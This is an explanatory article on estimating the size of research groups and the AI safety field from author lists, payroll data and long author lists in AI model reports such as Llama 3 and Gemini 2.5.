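# Counting research groups and AI safety researchers from author lists and publication records

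## What a headcount is and what an author list records

A research headcount is the number of people who work in a research group or field at a stated time. Governments use headcounts to compare countries, and funders use them to judge whether a field is short of people or short of money. AI safety, the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, has no register to count from, so estimates of its size (about 1,100 full-time-equivalent workers, by one 2025 estimate) usually start from records that exist for other reasons. Author lists, the names printed as authors on a paper or report, are among the easiest of these records to get. Each list is meant to give credit and assign responsibility for one piece of work, so turning many lists into a headcount takes several corrections.

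### Headcount and full-time equivalents

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), which national statistical offices follow when they measure research and development, gives the standard definitions. It defines headcount as the number of individuals who contribute to research in a reference period, usually a calendar year. A full-time equivalent, or FTE, is one person's full working time over that period. To get an FTE total, a statistical office divides the hours people actually spent on research by the hours a full-time worker conventionally works. No one can count as more than one FTE in a year, so the FTE total never exceeds the headcount.

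The manual asks for both numbers because many people do research on the side. Leave out a professor who mostly teaches, and the total effort comes out too low; enter her as a whole researcher, and it comes out too high. Its worked examples give a feel for the gap:

- full-time on research all year: 1 FTE
- full-time job, 30% of it research: 0.3
- full-time on research for six months: 0.5
- full-time job for six months, 40% of it research: 0.2
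- a 40% contract, all of it research: 0.4
- a 40% contract for six months, 60% of it research: 0.12

Those six people add up to 2.52 FTE, so their time share, the average fraction of a full working year they spend on research, is 0.42. The manual also excludes from both totals anyone who spends less than a tenth of a year on research, about 20 working days, while author lists have no such minimum.

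A headcount also depends on timing. The OECD allows a count on one date, an average over the year, or a total of everyone who took part during the year, and prefers the first. The yearly total is prone to double counting, since someone who changes employer in June can be counted by both employers. Adding up the headcounts of several organisations can also count people who hold two posts twice, and the OECD manual suggests reading such a total as a number of jobs.

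"Research group" has no comparably settled definition. For counting purposes it can be any set of people who work on a shared programme of research: a professor's laboratory, a team inside a company, or a whole field. Whoever does the counting chooses where the group ends, so two honest counts of one laboratory can differ because one includes technicians, students or an accountant and the other does not. In the manual's example, an accountant who works only for one research team counts as research staff, but the general accounting branch that handles that team's budget along with others does not.

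The manual recommends using personnel registers and payrolls for the headcount. Outsiders rarely have either, because employers keep staff lists private and a company has little reason to publish which of its engineers work on which problem. The main reason to count groups from publications is that papers are public and dated, and usually print an affiliation beside each name.

### How a name gets onto a paper, or stays off it

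Medicine has some of the most explicit rules on authorship. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), requires every author to meet four conditions: contribute substantially to the design of the work or to its data and analysis, help draft the paper or critically review it, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for the whole work. Contributors who don't meet all four belong in the acknowledgements. Winning the grant or generally supervising the research group is not enough by itself. Other fields have their own customs, often unwritten. Even under the ICMJE's rules, authorship is separate from group membership, since someone can spend a year collecting data and only be thanked in the acknowledgements.

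To estimate how many people author lists leave out, Paul-Hus, Mongeon and colleagues (2016), in *The sum of it all*, counted both the authors and the individuals thanked in about a million papers from 2015. Across twelve disciplines, the average rose from 4.98 authors per paper to 6.68 contributors. The gap varied by field, with physics papers averaging 10.7 authors and about one person thanked, and social science papers averaging 2.7 authors and 2.8 people thanked. Neither the author count nor the contributor count is a team size. Some of the people thanked only read a draft, and the database holds acknowledgements only for papers that name a funder.

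Many contributors get no mention. Paul-Hus and colleagues cite a 2002 study in which Laudel interviewed researchers and examined 133 publications. A third of the contributions earned only an acknowledgement and about half earned no public credit, so roughly one in six earned authorship. The study counted contributions, so one person may account for several, and someone not named in one paper may be an author of the next.

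Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, counted the research assistants whom economists thank in their working papers. Papers that did not disclose any use of AI named an average of 0.83 assistants, none of whom appeared on the author list. Fourie cautions that these credits measure contributions to a paper, not hours or employment. An assistant thanked in five papers is still one person, and if a project grows, the same assistant may work longer.

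Author lists also include some people who did too little to qualify, known as guest or "honorary" authors. Estimates of how common this is depend heavily on how the question is asked. *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences*, a meta-analysis of 19 surveys of low methodological quality, found that 26% of researchers reported an honorary co-author on their own paper when the survey gave no criteria, and 18% did when it referred them to the ICMJE criteria. The figure was 51% when researchers described what each co-author had done and the surveyors applied the criteria themselves. *And the credit goes to …*, a survey of social scientists that also used the ICMJE criteria, found that about 43% of papers had at least one honorary author and only about 3% had an omitted, or "ghost", author.

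These percentages overstate how much guest authors distort a headcount, because only guests from outside the group do so. A student who ran the experiments and never commented on the draft fails the ICMJE test but still works in the group. Only 134 of the honorary authors in the social science survey, across nearly 1,900 papers, had contributed nothing. *Automatically listing senior members of departments as co-authors is highly prevalent* reports that 20% of health researchers surveyed knew of this practice in their own department. A department head listed this way may have done nothing for the paper and still be on the department's staff. The low ghost figure understates how many group members an author list can miss, because it counts only people who met the criteria and were left off, not assistants and technicians who never met them.

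Large teams sometimes publish under a group name, with or without the members' own names, so a database may list a single "author" where dozens of people worked. Big physics projects list every member on every paper in alphabetical order (one 2015 paper had more than 5,000 authors), and some AI companies' reports on their models now list hundreds of names or more. The ICMJE lets authors decide the order of names. Many fields put the main contributor first, but an alphabetical list doesn't show who led the work.

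### Three ways to credit one paper

If a paper has ten authors, nine at a university and one at a company, the share credited to the company depends on the counting rule.

| Rule | University | Company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fractional counting, split by organisation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Fractional counting, split by author | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Lead-organisation counting | 1 | 0 | 1 |

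Full counting credits every organisation on a paper with one whole paper. Fractional counting divides a single credit, either equally among the organisations or in proportion to their authors. Lead-organisation counting gives the whole credit to the organisation that led the work. If a company supplies one of the ten authors on each of ten papers in a year, and a university supplies the other nine and leads the work, the company's output is ten papers under full counting, five or one under fractional counting, depending on how the credit is divided, and none under lead-organisation counting, although its staff is the same size in every case.

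Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, use a paper with the same nine-to-one split to argue for dividing credit by author. They concede that nobody knows who did what without further information, but argue that nine people probably did a good deal more than one. This is a reasonable default, but it is still an assumption about effort. Dividing by author also has a practical advantage, because splitting by organisation requires someone to decide, for every organisation in the dataset, whether names such as "Leiden University" and "Leiden University Medical Center" count as one organisation or two.

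These labels leave further choices unstated. Gauffriau (2020), in *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018*, found 32 distinct methods and complains that "full counting" refers to two of the common ones. One credits each organisation once, as in the table. The other gives each author a whole credit and then adds up the credits by organisation, which would give the university nine papers and the company one. The method in that review closest to lead-organisation counting is "straight" counting, which gives all the credit to the first author listed. On the invented paper, the two agree if a university author is listed first, but straight counting gives the whole paper to the company if the company's author is first.

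Anyone comparing organisations should therefore check the counting rule before the numbers. Some sources use two rules. Nature Index's *Frequently asked questions* explain that its database of articles from 145 science and health journals gives each institution a "Count", which is full counting, and a "Share", which splits credit for each article among its authors. The company would have a Count of 1 and a Share of 0.1, and the gap suggests that most of the authors worked elsewhere.

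None of these rules yields a headcount. Full counts add up to more than the number of papers that exist, as *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) notes. Fractional counts avoid this double counting, but they add up to the number of papers, not people. A laboratory of twenty people who publish one joint paper scores 1, while two people who each publish a paper alone score 2 between them. Longer author lists make the mismatch worse because a fractional total does not register the extra people, and Poleg's *Authors per AI Research Paper* finds that the teams behind AI papers are larger than they were three decades ago. Dividing the total by the average fractional output per person would give a headcount, but calculating that average for a group requires already knowing its headcount.

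### From distinct authors to people

A better starting point is the number of distinct authors: go through all the author lists and count each person once, however many papers they have. Ten papers by the same five people contain fifty printed names and five distinct authors. (Deciding which names belong to the same person is a job in itself, known as name disambiguation.)

Call the number of distinct authors A. Two corrections turn it into a headcount. Some of the authors do not belong to the group: outside collaborators, guests, people who have since left. The membership rate, q, is the share who do belong, so A × q authors are members. And some members never appear as authors. The coverage rate, p, is the share of the group's members who appear on at least one author list in the period. If H is the headcount, then H × p members are authors. Both products describe the same people, so H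 × p = A × q, and

H = A × q / p

With t for the time share, FTE = H × t.

Suppose a search finds 300 distinct authors, of whom 60% (q = 0.6), or 180, belong to the field. If only half of the field's members published in the period (p = 0.5), the field has 360 members. If members spend half their working time on the field on average (t = 0.5), that is 180 FTE. The FTE figure equals the number of member authors only because p and t are equal here.

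The estimate changes in proportion to A and q, so if either is 20% too high, the estimate rises 20%, to 432 people and 216 FTE. If t is 20% too high, the headcount stays at 360 but the FTE figure rises to 216. Setting the coverage rate, p, too high lowers the estimate because p is the divisor. At 0.6 instead of 0.5, the estimate falls by a sixth, to 300 people. Errors in p matter most when p is low. With 180 member authors, lowering p from 0.5 to 0.4 adds 90 people, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 900. Errors can cancel, as when q and p are both 20% too high, but they can also compound. If A, q and t are each 20% too high and p is 20% too low, the FTE figure rises from 180 to 389.

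Census offices have used a formula of this form for decades. National Academies' *Coverage Evaluation* describes how the US Census Bureau checked its count in 2000. The bureau ran a second survey, independent of the census, in a sample of areas. It then multiplied the census count by the share of census records that were correct (corresponding to q) and divided by the share of people in the second survey whom it could also find in the census (corresponding to p). The method's assumptions apply almost unchanged to author lists.

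One requirement is independence, meaning that whoever measures p needs a list of members that does not come from the papers. If an analyst builds the staff list from author lists, everyone on it is an author, p comes out at 1, and the estimate for the invented field falls from 360 people to 180. Matching university payrolls against publications avoids this problem. The census statisticians also require balance, meaning that both rates must use the same definition of a member. An analyst violates this by counting doctoral students as members when working out q but taking p from a study of professors.

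The same is true of the period. A three-year window includes more members than a one-year window, which raises p, but it also includes more people who have left by the date of the headcount, which lowers q. A coverage rate measured over one span of years therefore does not apply to author lists from another.

Coverage also differs between kinds of people, so applying one average rate to everyone can give a badly wrong total. For the 2000 census, the Census Bureau originally split the population into about 400 groups by age, sex, race, region and other traits, and corrected each group's count separately. Suppose a field has 100 member authors at universities, where 80% of researchers publish, and 100 at companies, where 20% do. Dividing each group's authors by its own rate gives 125 and 500 people, or 625 in all. Dividing all 200 authors by the simple average of the two rates, 50%, gives 400.

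## University payrolls compared with author lists

A payroll is a staff list that does not come from papers, so it can supply the coverage rate, p, in H = A × q / p. Ross, Glennon and colleagues (2022), in *Women are credited less in science than men*, compared grant payrolls at 20 American universities with journal articles and patents. To test whether women get less credit than men for the same work, they first had to establish who was in each team and which members appeared as authors. A headcount needs both facts. Their records cover 9,778 teams with 128,859 employees, 39,426 articles and 7,675 patents. Only about 17% of the employees were named as an author or inventor on any of those articles or patents.

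### How the payrolls became teams

The Institute for Research on Innovation and Science (IRIS) at the University of Michigan collects the payroll data. For each pay period, a university reports whom it paid, from which grant, and under what job title. Ross and colleagues used data from 57 campuses that had reported consistently from 2013 to 2016.

Ross and colleagues built each team around a principal investigator, the faculty member who leads a funded project. A principal investigator had to be paid from at least one research grant in each of the four years, always under a faculty title. The team was everyone paid from that investigator's grants: other faculty, postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after a doctorate), graduate students, research staff and undergraduates. They left out grants that paid 12 or more faculty members, which they treated as funding for research centres. They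 divided anyone who worked on several teams equally among those teams, so that nobody counts twice in the total.

A research group counted from payroll records consists of the people paid from its grant. The count includes a technician paid from the grant for one day but omits a student who works in the laboratory unpaid or on an outside fellowship.

Ross and colleagues assigned an article or patent to a team if it acknowledged one of the team's grants or listed a team member as an author. To match authors to people on the payroll, they first compared grant numbers, which appear both in the payroll and in many acknowledgements. They then compared names, followed by networks of colleagues. If two people were paid from the same grant and two authors with names similar to theirs share a paper, they are probably the same pair. The researchers ruled out a candidate if the universities differed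 or if the wording of the grant didn't match that of the paper. The documents date from 2014 to 2016.

### Who appears as an author

Ross and colleagues call the share of employees who appeared on at least one document the ever-author rate, which is a coverage rate measured from payrolls. Their supplement, *Women are Credited Less in Science than Their Male Counterparts*, also gives the job mix of the people they could match to a journal article from any year. The last column of the table is calculated from that job mix.

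| Job | Share of employees | Ever-author rate, 2014–2016 | Women | Men | Match to an article in any year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 14.85% | 45.70% | 41.25% | 48.86% | 65% |
| Postdocs | 8.63% | 25.17% | 22.35% | 27.31% | 44% |
| Graduate students | 24.15% | 18.69% | 14.97% | 21.37% | 36% |
| Research staff | 35.41% | 8.63% | 6.59% | 11.01% | 18% |
| Undergraduates | 16.96% | 2.61% | 2.22% | 3.10% | 7% |
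| All | 100% | 16.97% | 12.15% | 21.17% | 30% |

About 107,000 of the 128,859 employees never appeared on an author list in the three years. Research staff, a category that includes technicians and support workers, made up about two-fifths of that group. Faculty were 15% of the employees but 40% of the authors, so author lists greatly overstate their share of these teams.

The faculty rate of 45.70% looks too low to be a pure measure of authorship. It counts only about 8,700 of roughly 19,100 faculty members as authors. Yet about 9,800 faculty members, one per team, were principal investigators who held grant money for four years running. Even if every faculty author was one of these investigators, about a thousand of them would have had no article or patent in three years. Some may really have had none, but the matching probably missed others. Over a third of the faculty have no matching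 article from any year, which also suggests missed matches.

Anyone who borrows these rates should consider how they found their own authors, because the payroll rate includes the failures of one particular matching procedure. If 80 of 100 faculty members published, and an analyst who checks names by hand finds all 80, dividing by 45.70% gives an estimate of 175 people instead of 100.

### The rate per document

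Ross and colleagues also calculated an attribution rate, the chance that a given team member appears on a given document from the team. It was about 3.2%. They paired each document with every potential author, meaning all the team's faculty and anyone else on its payroll in the year before publication. That made 21,133,102 pairs, and the person was an author in 367,231 of them.

Those two totals give 1.7% rather than 3.2% because the 3.2% is weighted. Without weights, someone whose team produced 500 documents would count 100 times as much as someone whose team produced five, so the most productive teams would dominate. Ross and colleagues gave every person the same total weight. *Author Correction* (Ross, Glennon and colleagues, 2023) added the word "weighted" beside the figure, which the original article had omitted. It also reworded a sentence on the gender gap by field, which now says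 the gap remains for patents in eight of 13 fields. The original said it was "significant" in five. The correction did not change the ever-author rates.

A rate per document doesn't measure how many people appear at least once. If a team of 16 publishes 20 papers, each with exactly one team member among its authors, the rate per document is one in 16, or 6.25%. The ever-author rate is also 6.25% if the same professor is on all 20 papers, but it is 100% if every member is on at least one.

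The rate per document also depends heavily on who counts as a possible author. In the supplement, the rate for articles rises from 3.2% to 5.5% when undergraduates and research staff are excluded, and to 12.4% when only people on the grant acknowledged in the article are counted. Using the wrong rate can change a headcount about fivefold. Dividing 100 authors by 3.2% gives about 3,100 people, while dividing by the ever-author rate gives about 590.

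### When omission does not follow contribution

The table shows that men and women in the same job appear on author lists at different rates. Technicians may have a low rate because they seldom do work that earns authorship, but that would not explain the difference between men and women in the same job unless their work also differed. The overall gap between men and women is nine percentage points, partly because 48% of the women were research staff, compared with 29% of the men. If both had the same mix of jobs, the gap would still be 4.8 points.

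Ross and colleagues then compared people on the same team, adjusting for job title, days worked, publication date and whether the person was the principal investigator. Women were 13% less likely than men to be named on any given article and 58% less likely on any given patent. The payroll doesn't record what each person did for a paper, so differences in contribution could explain some of these gaps.

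Ross and colleagues also sent a survey to 28,000 published scientists to measure contribution more directly. Of the 2,660 who answered the question on exclusion, 43% of women and 38% of men said they had contributed to a paper that did not list them as an author. Among those excluded, 49% of women and 39% of men said the most likely reason was that others had underestimated their contribution, while 25% of women and 38% of men thought their contribution had not justified authorship. In written answers and interviews, scientists described unclear authorship rules, often set by senior researchers and influenced by personal relationships.

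These are self-reports, and most of the scientists contacted did not reply. The survey also reached only people who had published, so it provides no direct evidence about those who never appear on a paper and can't be used to calculate a coverage rate. It does give a reason to expect coverage to vary between laboratories that do the same work, depending on who decides the author list.

The gender gap also widened with citations. Ross and colleagues found no significant difference between women and men on uncited articles, but women were 20% less likely than men to be named on articles with 25 citations. An analyst who counts a field's researchers from its best-known papers will probably miss more women than one who uses all its papers.

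### Running the correction backwards

If a team's make-up is known, the ever-author rates can be used to estimate how many authors it has. The team in this table has 16 people.

| Job | People | Ever-author rate | Expected authors | People per author (1 ÷ rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 1 | 45.70% | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| Postdocs | 2 | 25.17% | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| Graduate students | 6 | 18.69% | 1.12 | 5.4 |
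| Research staff | 3 | 8.63% | 0.26 | 11.6 |
| Undergraduates | 4 | 2.61% | 0.10 | 38.3 |
| Total | 16 | | 2.4 | |

So about 2.4 members of a 16-person team should appear as authors over three years. The number depends on gender as well as job title. Using the separate rates for men and women, it would be 2.8 for a team of 16 men and 2.0 for a team of 16 women.

An outsider knows the authors but not the team size. To estimate it, the outsider can divide the number of authors in each job by that job's rate and add up the results. Suppose the team's papers name the professor, one postdoc and one graduate student. The estimate is 2.2 + 4.0 + 5.4, or about 12 people. It includes no research staff or undergraduates, because none of those seven people published. If one undergraduate also appears on a paper, the estimate rises by 38 people to 50.

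The method is right on average. The estimate for the four undergraduates averages four in the long run, but nine times out of ten none of them appears and the estimate is zero. The rest of the time it is 38 or more. If n people each appear independently with probability p, the standard deviation of the estimate (its typical distance from the truth) is √(n(1 − p)/p). This is 12 people for the four undergraduates and about 15 for the whole team, which is nearly the size of the team. The undergraduates account for 70% of the team estimate's variance.

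Adding up many teams removes most of this noise. For 1,000 such teams, or 16,000 people, the standard deviation is about 460, or 3%. It would be larger in practice, because members of one team tend to appear on the same papers. Adding teams doesn't reduce an error in the rate itself. Those 1,000 teams have 4,000 undergraduates, of whom about 104 are authors. A rate one percentage point too low gives an estimate of about 6,500 undergraduates, and a rate one point too high gives about 2,900. The same error in the faculty rate changes the estimate for 1,000 professors by about 2%.

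Author lists also rarely include job titles, so the analyst has to look up each author and may find a job the person took later. Recording one graduate student as an undergraduate adds 33 people to the count.

Dividing all authors by the overall rate of 16.97% avoids the tiny divisors and the need for job titles. For the example team, 2.4 authors would give an estimate of about 14 people, which is close to the actual size. But the overall rate only suits groups with roughly the same job mix as these payrolls. If an institute had five senior researchers and five postdocs who published at the faculty and postdoc rates, it would have 3.5 authors, and dividing by the overall rate would give 21 people, about double the actual ten. For small groups, it is usually better to estimate the number of people in senior jobs from authors and look for staff and undergraduates elsewhere, such as on the laboratory's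 website.

### How far the rates transfer

The rates describe only teams at research-intensive American universities during one period, each with a principal investigator who had steady grant funding. The sample has no companies or independent institutes, so it is unclear how well the rates apply to AI safety. Even for university teams, several features of the data limit what the rates can correct.

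Widening the publication window from three years to any year raises the share with a match from 17% to 30%, even though the longer search covers only articles and the shorter one also includes patents. The share roughly doubles for research staff and more than doubles for undergraduates. A one-year window would presumably give rates well below those in the table.

Short jobs have the opposite effect. The 128,859 employees are everyone who worked on the teams at any point in four years, so the total exceeds the number at work on any one date. Some stayed only for a summer, and others were hired too late in 2016 to have published by the end of that year. Employees matched to an article had worked 343 days on average, compared with 258 for the whole sample. A larger share of staff will publish in a laboratory where people stay for years, so dividing its author count by the payroll rates will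 overstate its size.

People can also go on appearing in a team's papers after they leave. According to the supplement, employees who left in 2013 had an average chance of being an author on a given article from their old team of 3.4% in 2014 and still 2.8% in 2017. Some of these articles may be the leavers' own later papers, because one team member among the authors is enough to link a document to the team. Former employees who still appear as authors lower the membership rate, q.

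In the IRIS data, "staff" is a broad label for people who are not faculty, postdocs or students. IRIS lists a technical paper by Clara del Junco and Stefan de Jong that sorts their job titles into finer groups. Many of these jobs would not lead to a paper however well someone did them. For faculty, postdocs and graduate students together, the ever-author rate is 28%, so dividing an author count by 17% to estimate the size of those three groups gives a figure about two-thirds too high.

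Outside co-authors can distort the estimate more than any of this, because the payroll rate does not cover them. If the 16-person team's papers carry six distinct names, two of them on the payroll, dividing two by the team's expected rate of 15.3% gives an estimate of 13 people, while dividing all six gives 39.

Differences between fields are modest by comparison. Dividing authors by headcount in the supplement gives 16.8% for computer science (738 of 4,382 people). The share ranges from 15.5% in multidisciplinary work to 21.0% in the physical sciences. These counts exclude people whose gender the researchers could not infer from their names. Ross and colleagues assigned fields by comparing grant titles with descriptions of each field, which may make the fields look more alike than they are.

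The ever-author rates are based on journal articles and patents, but computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences. Ross and colleagues looked at conference papers only in a side check on the gender gap, where they report a rate per document, not an ever-author rate. Coverage in computer science would be higher than 16.8% if conference papers counted, but the published tables don't show by how much.

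The ratio of authors to staff also changes over time, even at one university. *Resilience and Volatility in Academic Publishing* (2025) compares staff numbers at the University of Maribor in Slovenia with the number of distinct authors who gave the university as their affiliation. Between 2011 and 2016, the staff shrank while the number of authors kept growing. A staff estimate made by dividing the number of authors by a constant ratio would have risen throughout those years.

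Changes in who does the work can have a similar effect. In *The Effects of Minimum Wage Changes on University Research Labs and Scientific Careers* (2025), which IRIS lists as using its data, Ina Ganguli and Raviv Murciano-Goroff found that after a rise in the minimum wage, laboratories employed 7.1% fewer undergraduates and more graduate students. At the payroll rates, replacing one undergraduate with one graduate student raises the expected number of authors by 0.16. Estimating the laboratory's size from a single overall rate would then show growth of about one person, although its size is the same.

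Other studies start from rosters, but they don't fill the gap for junior and support jobs. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) uses faculty rosters from 393 American universities that grant doctorates, covering about 314,000 scholars between 2011 and 2020, with links to their articles. This far larger sample could give a better coverage rate for professors than Ross and colleagues had. But the rosters include only tenured and tenure-track faculty, so they leave out technicians, postdocs and students.

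A University of Sussex study of laboratory size, reported in The Scientist, found that publication output rises linearly with the number of members. It also found that principal investigators were on average five times as productive as other members, and postdocs three times as productive as doctoral students, so two laboratories with equal output can differ a good deal in size. The contrast is weaker in the payroll data, where faculty were about four times as likely as everyone else to appear as an author, and postdocs only 1.3 times as likely as graduate students. The samples differ, but counting distinct authors rather than papers should produce a smaller contrast.

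## AI model reports with hundreds or thousands of authors

University author lists leave out most of the people on the payroll, but AI companies sometimes list hundreds or thousands of people in reports on their models. Google's report on one family of language models, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), lists 3,295 people, according to Ars Technica as cited in Slashdot's *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers*. OpenAI's reports on its GPT-4o and o1 models list hundreds of people each. The usual term for lists this long is hyperauthorship. One such report can add more people to a count of distinct authors than all the other papers combined, and most of those people may work on something other than AI safety.

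### Who gets onto the list

Within a year, Meta changed how it credits contributors to its Llama models. *Llama 2* (Cucurull, Goyal et al., 2023) lists 68 people: 13 leaders, 28 core contributors and 27 contributors. It gives no criteria for these groups. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey et al., 2024) lists 559 names. Its core contributors worked on Llama 3 for at least two-thirds of the project's runtime, and its contributors for at least a fifth.

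The author list grew eightfold from Llama 2 to Llama 3, but the team probably grew by less. The Llama 3 project was broader, with experiments on images, video and speech, but Meta also seems to have been more generous about whom it listed as an author. The Llama 2 report thanks two executives for their leadership and support without listing them as authors, and a year later the Llama 3 report lists both as core contributors. The two totals alone don't show how much of the increase came from new staff and how much from the change in rule.

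Google's conventions vary from report to report. *Imagen 3* (Baldridge, Bauer and colleagues, 2024), a report on an image generator, defines a core contributor as someone who had "significant impact throughout the project" and a contributor as someone "partially involved with the effort". A third group, advisors, gave guidance and expertise. Google therefore defines core contributors by their impact and Meta defines them by their time, so the two groups aren't comparable.

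*CodeGemma* (Zhao, Hui and colleagues, 2024), a report on a set of Google's programming models, lists 26 authors. Seven of them are product managers, a program manager and four executive sponsors. The report also credits at least six people who are not authors for work on ethics and safety, so a count of safety staff based on the author list would miss them.

The Gemini 2.5 report has one undivided author list. A closing note describes over 3,000 individuals across Google, "including researchers, engineers, and operations staff", and sets no minimum contribution. David Ha, a machine learning researcher, noticed that the initials of the first 43 names spell out "GEMINI MODELS CAN THINK AND GET BACK TO YOU IN A FLASH". The first author is apparently first because his name begins with G, and the order can't be entirely random, although the note says it is.

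| Model | Report | Names | Minimum for a place on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma | Zhao and colleagues | 26 | None given |
| Llama 2 | Cucurull and colleagues | 68 | None given |
| Llama 3 | Grattafiori and colleagues | 559 | One-fifth of the project's runtime |
| Gemini 2.5 | *Gemini 2.5* | 3,295 | None given |

The title page of the Gemini 2.5 report lists only "Gemini Team, Google" as the author, and the individual names appear near the end. A database built from title pages would record one author instead of the 3,295 in the full text. Citations can also omit names. *Gemini 2.5* credits the report on the previous model, Gemini 1.5, to "Gemini Team" alone, but credits the CodeGemma report to a team and 26 named people. Some companies sign reports only with the company's name, so an outsider can't tell from the byline how many people did the work.

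A long author list can also name people who didn't write the document. The title page of *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) refers readers to an appendix for its author list, which has well over a thousand names. According to a footnote, the manuscript is an independent synthesis of public material, is not an official Meta publication, and credits "the Meta Llama contributors". The people listed may well have worked on Llama 4, but the appendix is no evidence that they had any part in this manuscript. A program that collects author lists could easily miss the footnote and add more than a thousand authors to its count.

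### How many full-time people the Llama 3 list represents

Meta gave time thresholds for listing contributors to Llama 3, so an outsider can roughly estimate the labour the names represent. *AI Hyperauthorship*, an October 2024 Language Log post, counted 222 core contributors and 311 other contributors in the version of the paper then available, for a total of 533 names.

The low estimate assumes that everyone worked the minimum time for their group. The core contributors then equal 222 × 2/3 = 148 full-time people and the contributors 311 × 1/5 = 62, for a total of 210. The high estimate assumes that everyone worked the maximum. For core contributors this is the whole runtime, and for contributors it is just under two-thirds of it, since anyone who reached two-thirds would be a core contributor. The total is then 222 + 311 × 2/3, or about 429.

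Meta has since revised the list. The November 2024 version has 236 core contributors and 323 contributors, but two names in the second group appear twice. If each repeated name is one person, there are 321 contributors and 557 people in total.

| | Version counted in October 2024 | Version of November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Core contributors | 222 | 236 |
| Contributors | 311 | 321 |
| Total | 533 | 557 |
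| Low estimate | 210 | 222 |
| High estimate | 429 | 450 |

If people were spread evenly between the thresholds, the newer list would represent about 336 full-time people, or 0.6 per name.

These estimates depend on how one reads "worked on Llama 3 for at least 2/3rd of the runtime". The natural reading is that it refers to how long someone was on the project, whatever share of each week they gave it. An engineer who spent every Friday on Llama 3 from start to finish would then be a core contributor, though she worked only a fifth of full-time hours. On this reading, 222 and 450 are lower and upper limits on the average number of people on the project at any one time. This headcount equals the number of full-time equivalents only if everyone worked on nothing else while they were on the project. If people gave it half their time on average, the range in full-time equivalents would be 111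 to 225. For the people listed, 450 is therefore still an upper limit on full-time equivalents, but the actual number could be below 222.

Converting the result to annual full-time equivalents also requires the project's length, which the definition doesn't give. For a nine-month project, 222 to 450 full-time people would be 166 to 338 FTE in a calendar year.

These counts leave out people who fell short of a fifth of the runtime. Grattafiori and colleagues thank nine senior figures for their support and another 180 people for "helpful contributions". If all 180 were just below the threshold, they would add the equivalent of 36 full-time people to the high estimate. They affect the headcount more, raising it from 557 to about 740.

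The true number is probably slightly lower, because some people seem to be in both groups under different spellings. The report thanks a "Narges Torabi" and lists a "Narjes Torabi" among the core contributors. Spellings also change between reports, as when Guillem Cucurull on the Llama 2 list becomes Guillem Cucurell. A program that matches exact spellings would count each pair as two people.

Meta lists people alphabetically by first name, and the revision also changed the first author from Abhimanyu Dubey, in the version that Language Log saw, to Aaron Grattafiori in the November version. Papers now cite the report under either name, so a citation database that relies on first authors could list it as two different works.

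The Llama 3 ratio of 0.4 to 0.8 full-time people per name depends on Meta's thresholds, so it may not hold for other companies. Applied to the 3,295 names Google lists for Gemini 2.5, it would give about 1,300 to 2,700 full-time people. But Google gives no threshold, so someone who spent a week on the model could be on the list. The list therefore shows only that the people named did the work of no more than 3,295 full-time people.

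### Why particle physics lists are easier to interpret

Particle physics papers have had author lists this long for years. ATLAS and CMS, two experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, list every qualified member on every paper. Their joint 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson has 5,154 authors, and names and institutions fill 24 of its 33 pages. Language Log described this as probably the record and noted that the Llama 3 list was about a tenth as long. Nine months later, Google's list was nearly two-thirds as long as the Higgs paper's. The two collaborations averaged about 2,600 authors each on that paper, fewer than Google listed. Guinness World Records gives the record to a 2021 paper by two surgical research collaborations, with 15,025 authors from 116 countries.

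A Slashdot commenter who appears to work in physics explains why its papers can have thousands of authors. It takes a few thousand people to build and run a detector as tall as a 14-storey building and to write the software that analyses its data. Every result depends on their work, so they are all credited as authors.

This custom makes a headcount easier because inclusion depends on membership, so the list is close to a membership roll and changes little from one paper to the next. If a collaboration publishes 100 papers in a year, any one of them gives roughly the number of distinct authors for the whole year. The list doesn't show who did the analysis for a given paper, but a headcount doesn't require that. The list also leaves out members who haven't yet qualified.

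Each of an AI company's author lists covers a single project, and the rules for inclusion can change with each model, but the lists do overlap. About 50 of the 68 people on the Llama 2 list are also on the Llama 3 list, so adding the older report to a count that already includes the newer one adds fewer than 20 people. The other 500 or so people on the Llama 3 list may have joined Meta in the year between the reports, moved from another team, or already been doing similar work without qualifying for the Llama 2 list.

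### People the long lists leave out

Even a list of 3,295 names is incomplete. Grattafiori and colleagues describe Llama 3 as the work of "a large number of people at Meta", and Google's note refers to individuals "across Google". Both descriptions leave out contributors employed by other organizations.

The largest such group is probably data annotators. Companies train language models partly on example answers that annotators write and on their choices between pairs of responses. Many annotators work for outside contractors. *Gemini 2.5* mentions human preference data among its training material, but its closing note, which names researchers, engineers and operations staff, doesn't mention annotators. Neither that note nor the Llama 3 acknowledgements give the number of annotators, so an outsider can't tell from them whether a company used dozens or thousands.

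Whether annotators belong in a headcount depends on its purpose. Someone who labels data for one model all year seems to have as good a claim to be counted as the research team's own accountant in the OECD's example. Most analysts estimating how many researchers work on a problem would leave annotators out, but they should say so, because a few thousand annotators could outnumber everyone else in the count.

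The Gemini report also includes work by Joel Zhang, an independent developer who built the system that lets Gemini play Pokémon. Google devotes several pages of an appendix to the system's results and thanks Zhang in the acknowledgements. He would belong in a count of everyone whose work is in the report, though not in a count of Google's staff.

Contribution statements could solve part of the problem. In the best-known standard, CRediT, authors state which of 14 roles each person filled, such as software, data curation or supervision. This helps to distinguish people who ran experiments from people who managed the budget. But "software" can describe both a person who fixed one bug and a person who wrote most of the code. CRediT also has no role for safety research, so a list divided by subject would be more useful for counting AI safety staff. Zhao and colleagues use subject headings, including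 "Ethics and Safety", but only for the people they thank. The Llama 3 list has time thresholds but no subjects, and the Gemini 2.5 list has neither.

### What one long list does to a count

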